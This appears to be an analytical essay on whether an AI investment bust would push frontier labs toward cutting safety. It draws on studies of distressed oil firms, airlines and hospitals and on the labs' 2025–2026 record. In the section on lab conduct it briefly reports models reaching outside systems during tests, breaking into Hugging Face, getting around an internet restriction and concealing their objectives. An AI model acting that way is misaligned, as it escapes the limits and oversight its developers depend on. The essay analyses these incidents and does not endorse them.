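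One reader replied that labs can cut spending on training and research quickly, while cloud companies are stuck with data centers that take years to pay for themselves. The reader argued that a crash would therefore make computing power cheap, which might leave labs no worse off overall. That argument doesn't hold for labs locked into long contracts. The post's author accepted it, but also worried that researchers freed from pressure to sell products might use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

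Another reader doubted that AI companies would fail at the same time and expected larger firms to buy any that failed. The author answered that the whole industry depends on belief in future profits, so if a leading company failed, investors would pull out of the others too. The reader eventually put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects the big developers to survive a crash and keep making progress, because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. He fears that advocates of safety rules would suffer more, because they earned their credibility by predicting rapid progress and politicians would take a crash as proof that they were wrong. If he is right, labs would come under financial pressure just as outside pressure to be careful weakened.

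*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also expects funders and journalists to lose interest in AI safety, but argues that a crash would mean there was more time to prepare, because there would be no bubble if today's language models were close to human-level AI. This assumes that disappointing technology would cause the crash. The autumn 2026 sell-off had several other causes, and a bust caused by tight credit could leave labs poor while their models were still improving quickly.

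Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American labs might try to survive by turning from consumer products to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis, because government spending is reliable. Military work isn't necessarily reckless, but a desperate lab might drop limits like those Anthropic set for the Pentagon.

Desperation and restraint could both happen, at different times. A lab might take its biggest risks in the months before it runs out of money, then be unable to train anything afterwards. If the crisis is slow, as Hepp expects, the dangerous period would be longer. Campaigners who waited for a lab to collapse before pressing for rules would be acting after that period had ended.

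### Whether shared distress makes each lab more reckless

In the earlier five-lab example, each lab has a 20% chance of failing, either independently or because a bust raises every lab's chance at once. Suppose each failing lab acts recklessly with probability 10%. Each lab then has a 2% chance of both failing and acting recklessly. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one reckless act is

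1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

In the version with a bust, each lab's chance is 5% if the bust comes and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall figure is

0.25 × (1 − 0.95⁵) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.99⁵) = 9.3%.

Clustering by itself therefore makes almost no difference. The result changes if a bust also affects how each failing lab behaves:

| Chance that a lab failing in a bust acts recklessly | At least one reckless act, if the bust comes | At least one reckless act, overall |
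|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 22.6% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 13.9% |

With only two exposed labs, doubling the chance of recklessness in a bust from 10% to 20% raises the overall figure from 3.9% to 6.2%. These calculations leave out labs that gamble successfully and survive, so they understate the number of reckless acts. The International AI Safety Report warns that in highly competitive markets, risk-taking may become common among the surviving firms.

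There are good reasons to think shared distress would make each lab more willing to gamble. Fewer healthy rivals would be able to buy a failing lab. Surviving would also be worth more, since the only remaining lab could win the others' customers. And if Leicht is right about politics, fewer outsiders would demand caution.

Other effects would make labs less willing to cut safety. If rivals are also cutting back, a lab that delays a release by two months loses fewer customers. A supplier with empty data centers gains little by evicting a lab that pays part of its rent, so it may give the lab more time. Managers may also feel less desperate to avoid a failure that everyone blames on the market. Labs might expect a government rescue too, which could make them calmer or more careless.

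The owners' incentive to gamble depends heavily on what causes the bust. If businesses stop wanting AI, winning the market is worth less. In the example of the lab that owes $100 billion, suppose a successful gamble would make the lab worth only $120 billion instead of $180 billion. The owners' expected gain falls from $16 billion to $4 billion, and a modest chance of prosecution or disgrace might be enough to stop them. If lenders pull back while customers still want AI, the lab is just as short of cash, but a successful gamble would still make it worth $180 billion.

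## What studies of distressed firms in other industries found

Economists have studied whether oil companies, airlines and hospitals become more reckless when they run short of money. A company in trouble could become more dangerous in two ways. It could spend less on precautions, for example by putting off maintenance because it needs the cash now. Or it could deliberately choose a risky project because only a big win would rescue it.

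A company that cuts maintenance to save money takes on more risk only as a side effect, and it should resume the maintenance once it has money again. A company that gambles wants the risk and may even spend extra to get it. If labs behaved like the first company, a bust could make them less safe long before they faced ruin, and a loan would help. If they behaved like the second, the danger would come mainly from labs close to failure, and a lender who took control might stop it.

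Most studies cover gambling by managers or harm to people, but not both. Finance researchers have looked for gambling in the projects that companies choose, which seldom endanger anyone. Studies of accidents, injuries and deaths measure harm but can't show what managers were trying to do.

### Oil companies that became more cautious

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tested for gambling among 184 American oil and gas companies. Their annual filings separate exploration for new oil or gas from development, which means drilling where a company already knows there is some. About 26% of the exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of the development wells.

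Exploration can also pay off enormously. Gilje (2015), a working paper, found that a company's discoveries in a year were worth ten times what it had spent on exploring in 13% of cases, and less than it had spent in 27%. A well takes between one and a few months to drill, so one big discovery could save a struggling company in time. If desperate companies gamble, we would expect them to do it through exploration.

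They did the opposite. The average company put 32% of its drilling and land budget into exploration, and every sign of financial trouble went with a lower share:

| Situation | Change in exploration share, relative to the average | What 32% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default higher by one standard deviation | −6.8% | 30% |
| Debt higher by one standard deviation | −8.5% | 29% |
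| Debt in the top quarter of the sample | −21.6% | 25% |
| Year before bankruptcy | −23.8% | 24% |
| Hit harder by a price crash | −75.3% | 8% |

In the first three rows, caution might have caused the debt, because a company that plans to be cautious can safely borrow more. The bankruptcy figure is harder to explain that way, though it is based on only 16 bankruptcies.

To deal with this problem, Gilje used the unexpected price crashes of 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, the futures price of oil for that December was $94 a barrel, but oil cost only $41 when December came. Natural gas had a smaller drop, from a futures price of $9.00 per unit to $5.94. Two companies with similar debts could therefore end up in very different condition if one owned more oil and the other more gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% at the harder-hit companies and from 4% to 18% at the comparison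 companies.

The harder-hit companies then cut their exploration share by about 24 percentage points more than the others did. They invested similar total amounts afterwards, so they had moved money into safer wells rather than simply stopped drilling. The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the estimate comes from two crashes and a matched subset of companies. But the two groups showed no such difference in 2001 or 2005, when there was no crash.

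A 1998 paper by Andrade and Kaplan examined 31 companies that had got into trouble after taking on very large debts. Gilje reports that it similarly found no evidence that these companies made large or unusually risky investments. Gilje also cites a study by Joshua Rauh, which found that company pension funds took less risk as the companies' finances worsened.

### Companies that took more risk

*Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found evidence that distressed companies gamble, using 40 years of American data on how companies respond to uncertainty. A healthy company usually invests less when the future is unclear, because it can wait and learn more. Owners who expect to lose everything have less reason to wait, and a wider range of outcomes improves their chance of recovery. Distressed companies did invest more when markets were volatile,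 and their investments created less value at those times.

This evidence for the gamble is indirect because it rests on the timing of the spending. Incompetent managers might also invest at a bad time, and their incompetence may be why the company is distressed.

Hurricanes allow a cleaner test, because a storm can damage a company's finances whatever its managers are like. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that moderately distressed industrial companies responded to a hurricane by moving into riskier, less valuable lines of business. A company that only wanted to save cash would have no reason to do that. According to the paper's preprint, these companies then failed unusually often. Highly distressed companies didn't make the same move, apparently because creditors had taken control of them.

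### New Century and its interest-only loans

The most detailed case is New Century, once the second-largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States. *Going for broke* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2010) uses a random fifth of its loan records, covering almost 740,000 applications. By the end of 2003, New Century held more than $8 billion of mortgages, many with interest rates fixed for at least the first two years. It had financed them with variable-rate debt.

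The Federal Reserve began raising rates in June 2004. Landier and colleagues estimate that this alone would cut the value of New Century's fixed-rate loans by about $270 million, when its shareholders' equity was roughly $1.3 billion. Higher rates also made its standard adjustable-rate loan harder to sell to borrowers, and the share of approved borrowers who turned it down rose from 40% to 60%.

In the same year, New Century started offering interest-only loans, on which borrowers paid only interest for at least the first two years. These and a similar product grew from nothing to about 35% of its lending. When the interest-only period ended, the monthly payment jumped by at least 30% on average. Many borrowers could cope only by refinancing, which usually required their house to have gained value. The average default rate for interest-only loans was 12.8%. Their chance of default was 8.5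 percentage points higher where house prices grew slowly.

So the new loans would do well if the housing boom continued, and New Century needed the boom to continue anyway. Landier and colleagues use a small model to show why this would suit its owners. They write the return on a new project as

u = α + βR + ε,

where R is the return on what the company already owns, β measures how closely the project follows it, α is the part of the return that doesn't depend on R, and ε is luck. The owners care only about cases in which the company survives, so they prefer the project to holding cash if

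α − r + β × (average R when the company survives) > 0,

where r is the safe interest rate. Using New Century's accounts for 2004 and an assumed 3% chance of default, the average R in surviving cases is 6%. The owners would then accept a project whose α is five percentage points below the safe rate, as long as β is above 0.83. The temptation can therefore be strong at a company that is nowhere near insolvent.

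For a lab, the equivalent would be a commitment that pays off only if the AI boom lasts, such as another long contract for computing power. That would make the lab more financially fragile, but not necessarily make its models more dangerous.

There are good reasons to doubt that New Century was gambling. Its interest-only loans had low initial payments, so they would also have appealed to a lender that only wanted to keep up sales after demand dropped. New Century made more of these loans in expensive areas, which fits either explanation, because buyers there most need low payments. Landier and colleagues also found that other subprime lenders moved to similar loans at about the same time. The rate rise may have pushed all of them toward gambling, or they may have copied one another, and which of these happened can't be determined by studying one company.

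Black (2015), in *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst*, rejects the gambling story and says that investigations of failed savings and loan associations had already refuted it in 1984. He calls New Century a "classic accounting control fraud", in which managers make bad loans because the loans produce impressive profits at first, and get rich before the losses arrive. Landier and colleagues argue that the three founders were not looting the company, because they still owned shares worth $147 million in 2005 and had sold fewer shares than the company gave them. That is reasonable evidence that they wanted the shares to stay valuable, but people who inflate a company's profits often want that too.

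### Lenders who can step in

Chen and Duchin describe the evidence on risk-shifting as mixed, and lender control seems to explain much of the disagreement. In Gilje's study, the companies that cut risk most had more bank debt, debts that fell due sooner, and stricter loan conditions. None of the loans limited exploration directly. But if a bank can demand repayment when a company's debts exceed four times its yearly earnings, a few dry wells could push the company over that limit, so its managers have good reason to drill somewhere safer. Gilje's comparison between types of borrower also can't rule out that companies that choose bank loans are more cautious to begin with.

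The hurricane study similarly found that companies in moderate trouble still controlled their own decisions and took more risk, while those in deep trouble had broken their loan conditions and had creditors watching them. This suggests that the most dangerous period comes before lenders step in, when managers are worried but still free to act. WorldCom also began hiding its costs well before it lost its investment-grade rating.

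A debt's due date matters because the lender can refuse to renew the loan. A company that must renew its loan in six months has to show the lender what it has been doing, while one whose next repayment is ten years away has years to change strategy without asking anyone.

But short-term debt didn't restrain New Century, which used short-term credit lines to fund mortgages until it sold them. Its debt rose from five times its equity in 2002 to 11 times in 2005. Lenders who believed in the housing boom had little reason to object to mortgages that depended on it. If a lab's lenders believe in an AI boom, they might be just as relaxed about its plans until the boom ends.

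A lab would probably face less of this control from lenders than an oil company does. OpenAI has raised most of its money from shareholders, and some of Anthropic's computing commitments run until 2045. The suppliers owed that money don't get a chance every six months to refuse to renew a loan, and they also want the lab to keep buying. A bank that would object to a dry well might also welcome an early model release, because it would bring in cash.

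On this reading, the oil companies' caution isn't very reassuring about safety, because they gave up uncertain discoveries for wells likely to earn money soon. A lab with the same priorities might drop its long-shot research and rush its next model to customers. That would reduce the lab's financial risk but put other people in more danger.

### Airlines, factories and hospitals short of money

Research on safety itself started with airlines. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and near-accidents, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe had found no clear link between profits and accidents. Crashes are so rare that even 30 years of industry-wide data can leave the link uncertain.

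Bad management can also lower an airline's profits, and it could cause accidents by itself. Georges Dionne and co-authors studied Canadian carriers in *Debt, Moral Hazard and Airline Safety* (1997) and treated maintenance as something that passengers and lenders can't easily observe. An airline in financial trouble can therefore cut maintenance without immediately losing customers or paying more interest. Testing at an AI lab is also hard for outsiders to observe.

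Because crashes are rare, Phillips and Sertsios (2013) counted mishandled bags and late flights in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* Airlines' service got worse when they were in financial distress and improved again once they were in bankruptcy. This fits firms cutting care to save money better than it fits firms gambling. Unlike an airline that is still trying to pay everyone, a bankrupt one can stop paying many of its old debts while the court case continues, which leaves more money for running the business. It also has to persuade passengers to keep booking.

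However, lost luggage is a poor proxy for safety. An airline may tolerate late flights because they are cheap and legal, while still protecting the maintenance that prevents crashes. Safety inspectors can ground its planes for poor maintenance but not for delayed luggage.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) provides the best evidence that companies spend less on safety when they are short of money. Using injury records from American workplaces, it found that injury rates were higher at companies with more debt and rose after a company's cash flow fell. Injury rates also dropped when companies received extra cash. This suggests that managers wanted safer workplaces but couldn't afford them, since managers who took risks on purpose would have no reason to stop after a windfall.

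The companies' value fell substantially as injury rates rose. This means that companies short of money cut safety spending even though they would later bear part of the cost of the injuries.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) similarly found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of distress, were more likely to recall products and had more severe recalls. Recall counts could understate the problem, because a company that can't afford a recall may put it off. They could also overstate it if regulators watch struggling companies more closely.

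Hospitals provide the most serious evidence, because the harm includes deaths. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators began testing whether large banks could survive another one, and the tests led some banks to lend less. *Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla et al., 2024) compared hospitals that borrowed from the tested banks with other hospitals. A hospital doesn't decide whether regulators test its bank, so the comparison largely avoids the objection that bad hospitals have both poor finances and poor care.

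The hospitals that lost credit used their beds and equipment more intensively, but the quality of their care fell. More of their patients had to return after treatment and more died, even after allowing for how ill they had been. The hospitals seem to have tried to earn more from what they already had rather than gamble.

Many American hospitals are nonprofits, and nearly all of their doctors and nurses want their patients to live. If good intentions don't protect patients when credit is scarce, a lab's safety mission may not protect the public either. Ownership may matter more when firms gamble deliberately. Landier and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Esty, which found that savings and loan associations owned by shareholders took more risk than similar ones owned by their customers. Anthropic has both shareholders and a trust, so it is somewhere in between.

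None of these safety studies shows managers choosing danger because it might save the company. The evidence for deliberate gambling comes from studies of investment decisions, mainly Eisdorfer's work on volatile periods and the research on companies hit by hurricanes. In the safety studies, people were hurt when companies were trying to save or earn money. A lab in financial trouble could do both, but there is much more evidence of harm to people from trying to save or earn money than from deliberate gambling.

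### Making Texas oil producers insure themselves

Texas tried compulsory insurance as a remedy for oil and gas producers that can't pay for the harm they cause. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 law required producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each premium on the producer's finances and safety record, so careless producers paid more.

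*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the rule's effects using differences in when and how it affected producers. Small producers produced less, and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production, which may have been doing more harm than good, stopped altogether.

A 2014 version of the study found that about 6% of producers closed almost immediately, most of them small and with poor environmental records. Output at the smallest 80% of the surviving producers fell by about 5%, while the largest 20% produced as much as before. Groundwater contamination was among the problems that declined.

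The law therefore led some careless producers to leave the industry and the small ones that stayed to take more care. The results support Shavell's theory that a company with few assets takes too little care. They don't show that those producers were gambling, since a producer that neglects an old well is mostly saving money.

The requirement fell far short of full protection. Its cost depended on how many wells a producer had. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year during the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. A campaigner told the magazine that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them. A fixed sum per company covers too little when many companies fail at once, as could happen in an AI bust.

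A similar rule for labs would be much harder to price. An insurer can estimate what it costs to plug a well because companies have plugged thousands of them. No lab has caused a catastrophe that an insurer could use to set a premium, and the damage could be more than any insurer could pay. If insurers charged according to financial strength, as in Texas, the rule would also favor Google and Meta over OpenAI and Anthropic. That might leave fewer labs racing, but it wouldn't help unless the richer labs were also more careful. The larger producers in Texas had better records, but nobody knows whether that holds for AI.

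### How far these results carry over to AI

Injuries and lost bags are common enough for researchers to detect changes in their rates. Suppose 100 factories, each with 1,000 workers, have a total of 3,000 injuries in a normal year. If a shortage of money raises injuries by 10%, there will be 300 more. Chance alone would rarely change the total by much more than 100, so a researcher could see the effect within a year.

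The same approach would not work for an AI catastrophe. Suppose being near ruin doubles a lab's yearly chance of causing one, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Five healthy labs would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 90% for five labs near ruin. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about whether distress had doubled the danger.

Another difference is that a stolen or misused AI model could harm people who have never heard of the lab. Airline passengers, factory workers and hospital patients deal directly with the company that harms them, and they can leave or sue, or a regulator can act for them. The Texas wells are the closest match in this respect, because neighbors and taxpayers bear much of the damage, often after the company has gone.

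Regulation probably made the measured effects smaller. An airline short of money can legally cut maintenance only so far, and inspectors check. Labs have more freedom to decide how much testing is enough, so the same financial pressure could lead to larger cuts. But the link between airlines' finances and safety was stronger among small carriers, and the largest labs have well-known names and a lot to lose, which may discourage cuts.

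Another difference is that a factory saves money directly by skipping repairs, while a lab would mainly save time by shortening its tests. The closest comparison may be the hospitals, which tried to get more out of the same beds and equipment. If so, the first sign of trouble at a lab would be rushed work, and its safety budget might not change at all.

Researchers could look for that haste by counting smaller events, as Phillips and Sertsios did with mishandled luggage. They could record how many days outside testers get with each model, how often a lab releases a model after a failed test, or how quickly it fixes a known weakness. This data would accumulate within months instead of decades. But labs decide how much of it to publish, and a lab that was cutting back on safety would have a reason to publish less.

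## How AI developers have behaved under commercial pressure

The direct evidence about labs is a short record of policies, pauses and releases from when they faced pressure from rivals but could still pay their bills. No lab in this record was near ruin. Press reports up to early December 2026 describe no bankruptcy at any frontier developer, and the two most exposed labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, each had at least $100 billion that autumn.

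### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became. The company said it would have to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

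Under Anthropic's new safety policy, whether the company holds back a risky system can depend on whether a competitor has already released a similar one, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic also blamed politics for the change, arguing that governments now cared more about competitiveness and growth. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists Anthropic's own planned measures in a section on what the whole industry would need to do.

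The employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They argue that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accept that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They also think some of the old requirements distorted safety work, and welcome the new risk reports and the move toward outside review.

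Anthropic could still raise money easily when it made this change. Three months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had promised to invest up to $15 billion in it. So competition was enough to weaken a safety promise even without a cash shortage. A shortage would probably add to that pressure, but the change is poor evidence of how much, since its main advocate had wanted it for about a year and gave reasons unrelated to money.

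OpenAI already had a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These clauses create a way for recklessness to spread, much as defaults do in Davis and Lo's model. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of releasing a badly tested model on its own initiative, and a 30% chance of following each lab that does. Each lab's total chance is then

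1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)⁴ = 20%,

or double what it would be if the labs ignored one another. One desperate lab could therefore lower standards at labs with plenty of money. But if a bust made every lab slow down, there would be fewer risky releases to match, and the clauses would matter less.

### Shorter tests and lost safety staff

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, down from months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This may be true, but the reply is weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't rushing, since a lab that was rushing would say the same.

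A year earlier, OpenAI had disbanded its team working on how to control more capable future systems after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing a company he was leaving, but he knew more about its priorities than almost anyone outside it.

Neither case involved a company running out of money. OpenAI had just agreed to a funding round at a $300 billion valuation when the report about its testing appeared. The hospitals that lost access to credit also tried to get more out of their existing resources, but competition alone seems to have been enough to make OpenAI shorten its tests.

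### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology because it would not lift its bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in court. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

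Anthropic's conduct in this dispute is some of the better evidence for restraint, because no accident forced it to act and giving in would have ended an expensive dispute just before its listing. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections.

The government business at stake was small, however, and some customers and engineers may have admired the refusal.

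### Anthropic's pauses before its listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that three days later the company published a post arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to To Vima, the post proposed a global agreement and a way to verify that competitors complied. After reading the final prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

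Even so, Anthropic paused some work unilaterally. It delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks in the summer, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error.

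Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep going. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Thezvi thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality for part of that time.

Anthropic had mixed reasons for pausing tests and higher-risk training. The pause followed incidents in which models accessed outside computer systems during safety tests, which Anthropic attributed to a testing partner's mistake. After those incidents, carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend to regulators or future shareholders. Suspending tests also makes a model safer only if the company delays the model's release until testing resumes.

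The month's delay for security looks more voluntary, because no reported incident prompted it. But it also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, since a rival with a stolen model could offer the same service without paying to develop it. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will spend time on security when the company and the public both benefit, but weaker evidence that it will take precautions that only protect outsiders.

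### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a pause in other training of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

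Bloomberg reported at about the same time that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion. Investors might well have preferred to see a new product delayed, even though this postponed revenue that might impress them, because releasing a model that then caused a public disaster could have ended the fundraising.

The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading labs, including OpenAI. Reuters confirmed the investigation on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The pauses may have reflected sincere concern about safety, but concern about the investigation would have led to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell the two motives apart.

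OpenAI still began releasing a powerful new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between the two pauses. It was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and only a small group of testers could use its most dangerous functions. Whether this release was a careful compromise or a concession to commercial pressure depends on how well those limits worked.

### What the pauses cost

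| Date | Decision | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI let itself relax its rules if a rival did | New funding agreed at a $300 billion valuation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Up to $15 billion promised three months earlier |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | About $131 billion at the end of June |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused part of its training | At least $100 billion a month later |
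| September 2026 | OpenAI paused more training and shelved a model | Over $100 billion, while seeking $30 billion more |

Suppose a lab delays a release by a month as a precaution and loses $800 million in sales. For a lab with $131 billion, that is 0.6% of its cash. For the imaginary developer described earlier, which has $5 billion left and spends $10 billion a year more than it takes in, the loss is 16% of its cash, and the company runs out of money about a month sooner. The precaution is cheap for Anthropic, but it could decide whether the imaginary developer lasts until its next funding round.

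Investors didn't seem to hold the pauses against Anthropic. After it disclosed them, its listing attracted orders for seven times the shares on sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*. So a lab can pause and still raise more money while funding is plentiful. But those buyers expected Anthropic to make up the lost time, and a lender to a failing lab would have less reason to wait.

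### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic treats safety partly as a competitive handicap. It warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", and that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the directors' duties to the public may also conflict with the company's financial performance. Amodei had been more optimistic in a September essay, arguing that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

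The prospectus also describes safety problems that would get harder to manage in a bust. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its safety research and have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that if Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". A lab short of cash would be tempted to leave such a model on sale. Two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so either could probably win concessions from it in a crisis.

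Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even a lab with $131 billion could therefore face what Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem if the harm were large enough. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. This gives labs a reason to care about each other's conduct. If a failing lab caused such an incident, its healthier rivals might lose customers and funding while also coping with a bust.

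David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Thezvi found this race described even more directly in Anthropic's business plan, saying that the company aims to have its AI improve itself and expects to lose to rivals if it fails. If Anthropic's managers believe this, they could see a long pause as giving up the company.

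These warnings may make restraint a little easier, because shareholders who were told that Anthropic may give up revenue for safety would find it harder to complain later that it had misled them. A commenter on the post about Anthropic's original policy argued that its board could fire the chief executive for safety reasons and win in court, even if this cost shareholders a great deal, provided the board had followed a reasonable process. The commenter doubted that the trust would be much of a check in practice.

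Ordinary shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to speed up its releases, because the company gave its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a special share. A fund that wants faster releases can sell its shares or refuse to buy more. But if Anthropic needed new money, investors could demand changes as a condition of funding it.

### After the autumn sell-off

Falling share prices don't yet seem to have changed either lab's public position on safety. In the week Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq Composite had its worst weekly fall in more than six years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). Amodei promised on listing day to resist business pressure.

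The share price still creates a new pressure. Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* reports that investors were paying about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous year, and quotes an investment manager who thinks that price assumes years of rapid growth. Delaying a model would now affect public quarterly results. The founders' combined wealth, which Hindustan Times puts at $166 billion, also depends on the shares, so they have reason to avoid both a scandal and a disappointing quarter.

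OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September only once it was confident in additional safeguards. By late October, the commentator thezvi was expecting version 6.2 of Astra. This suggests that few people thought the pause would last, though it doesn't establish when training resumed or what safeguards OpenAI added.

Political pressure on labs may also be increasing, although Leicht feared that a crash would discredit the people calling for safety rules. Hindustan Times reports that investors worry about a Democratic sweep in the November midterm elections because they expect it to change how the government regulates AI. If they are right, labs could face tighter rules and scarcer money at the same time, which would make it harder for them to make the quiet safety cuts that worry researchers.

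### Richer developers are not rated safer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked independent experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. They gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades came before Anthropic's rewrite and the 2026 pauses.

Meta and Google DeepMind, which are backed by large corporate profits, scored lower on safety practices than two companies that lost billions of dollars that year. This suggests that a lack of money isn't the main reason for weak safety practices, but other differences between the companies could easily hide any effect of money. Anthropic's founders, for example, started it partly because they worried about AI risk. Following one lab as its cash ran down would be a fairer test.

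### Why the record cannot settle the matter

Suppose one kind of lab stays careful even if that might ruin it, while another is careful only while it can afford to be. With $100 billion, either would probably pause after an embarrassing incident. If the chance of pausing is 80% for the first kind and 70% for the second, someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would, after seeing a lab pause, raise the probability that it is the first kind only from 50% to 53%.

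Now suppose the lab has two months of cash left, and the chances of a pause are 60% and 10%. A single pause would then raise the estimate to 86%. That pause would be stronger evidence than all the pauses of 2026 combined, especially since labs made those in response to similar incidents, so they aren't independent.

The evidence that pressure erodes safety has the same weakness. OpenAI's shorter tests and Anthropic's rewritten policy show that labs will weaken safeguards to keep up with competitors, but both companies, though unprofitable, were still attracting new funding. A lab short of cash might cut safety much further, or it might no longer need to hurry because its rivals had slowed down.

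## How rescue, takeover and bankruptcy would change the incentives

How a lab spends its last two months of cash depends partly on what its managers expect to happen afterwards. If they expect a rescue, they have less reason to fear running out of money. If they expect to lose the company, they may gamble to keep it, or they may have been careful years earlier to avoid running short of cash.

Someone would also have to look after the failed lab's models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

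### Who would control the models

| What happens to the lab | Who controls the models | Who decides on security staff | Who decides on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money on harsh terms | The lab | Managers, on a budget investors accept | Managers, perhaps with investors' deadlines |
| Purchase by a larger company | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Court-supervised reorganization | Usually the existing managers | Managers, on a budget lenders accept | Usually the managers |
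| Sale of its assets | One or more buyers | Managers or a trustee until the sale, then each buyer | Each buyer |
| State money without control | The lab | Managers | Managers |
| State ownership | Officials or their appointees | Officials or their appointees | Officials or their appointees |

A buyer such as Google would have its own security team and could afford to delay a release. But it could also scrap the lab's safety rules as soon as the deal closed.

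Selling the assets separately would probably be worst for security. Unlike a failed telecom carrier's network, which only one buyer could own, a model can be copied. If creditors licensed the same weights to five bidders to raise more money, there would be five copies to protect, and the people who knew how to protect them might have left.

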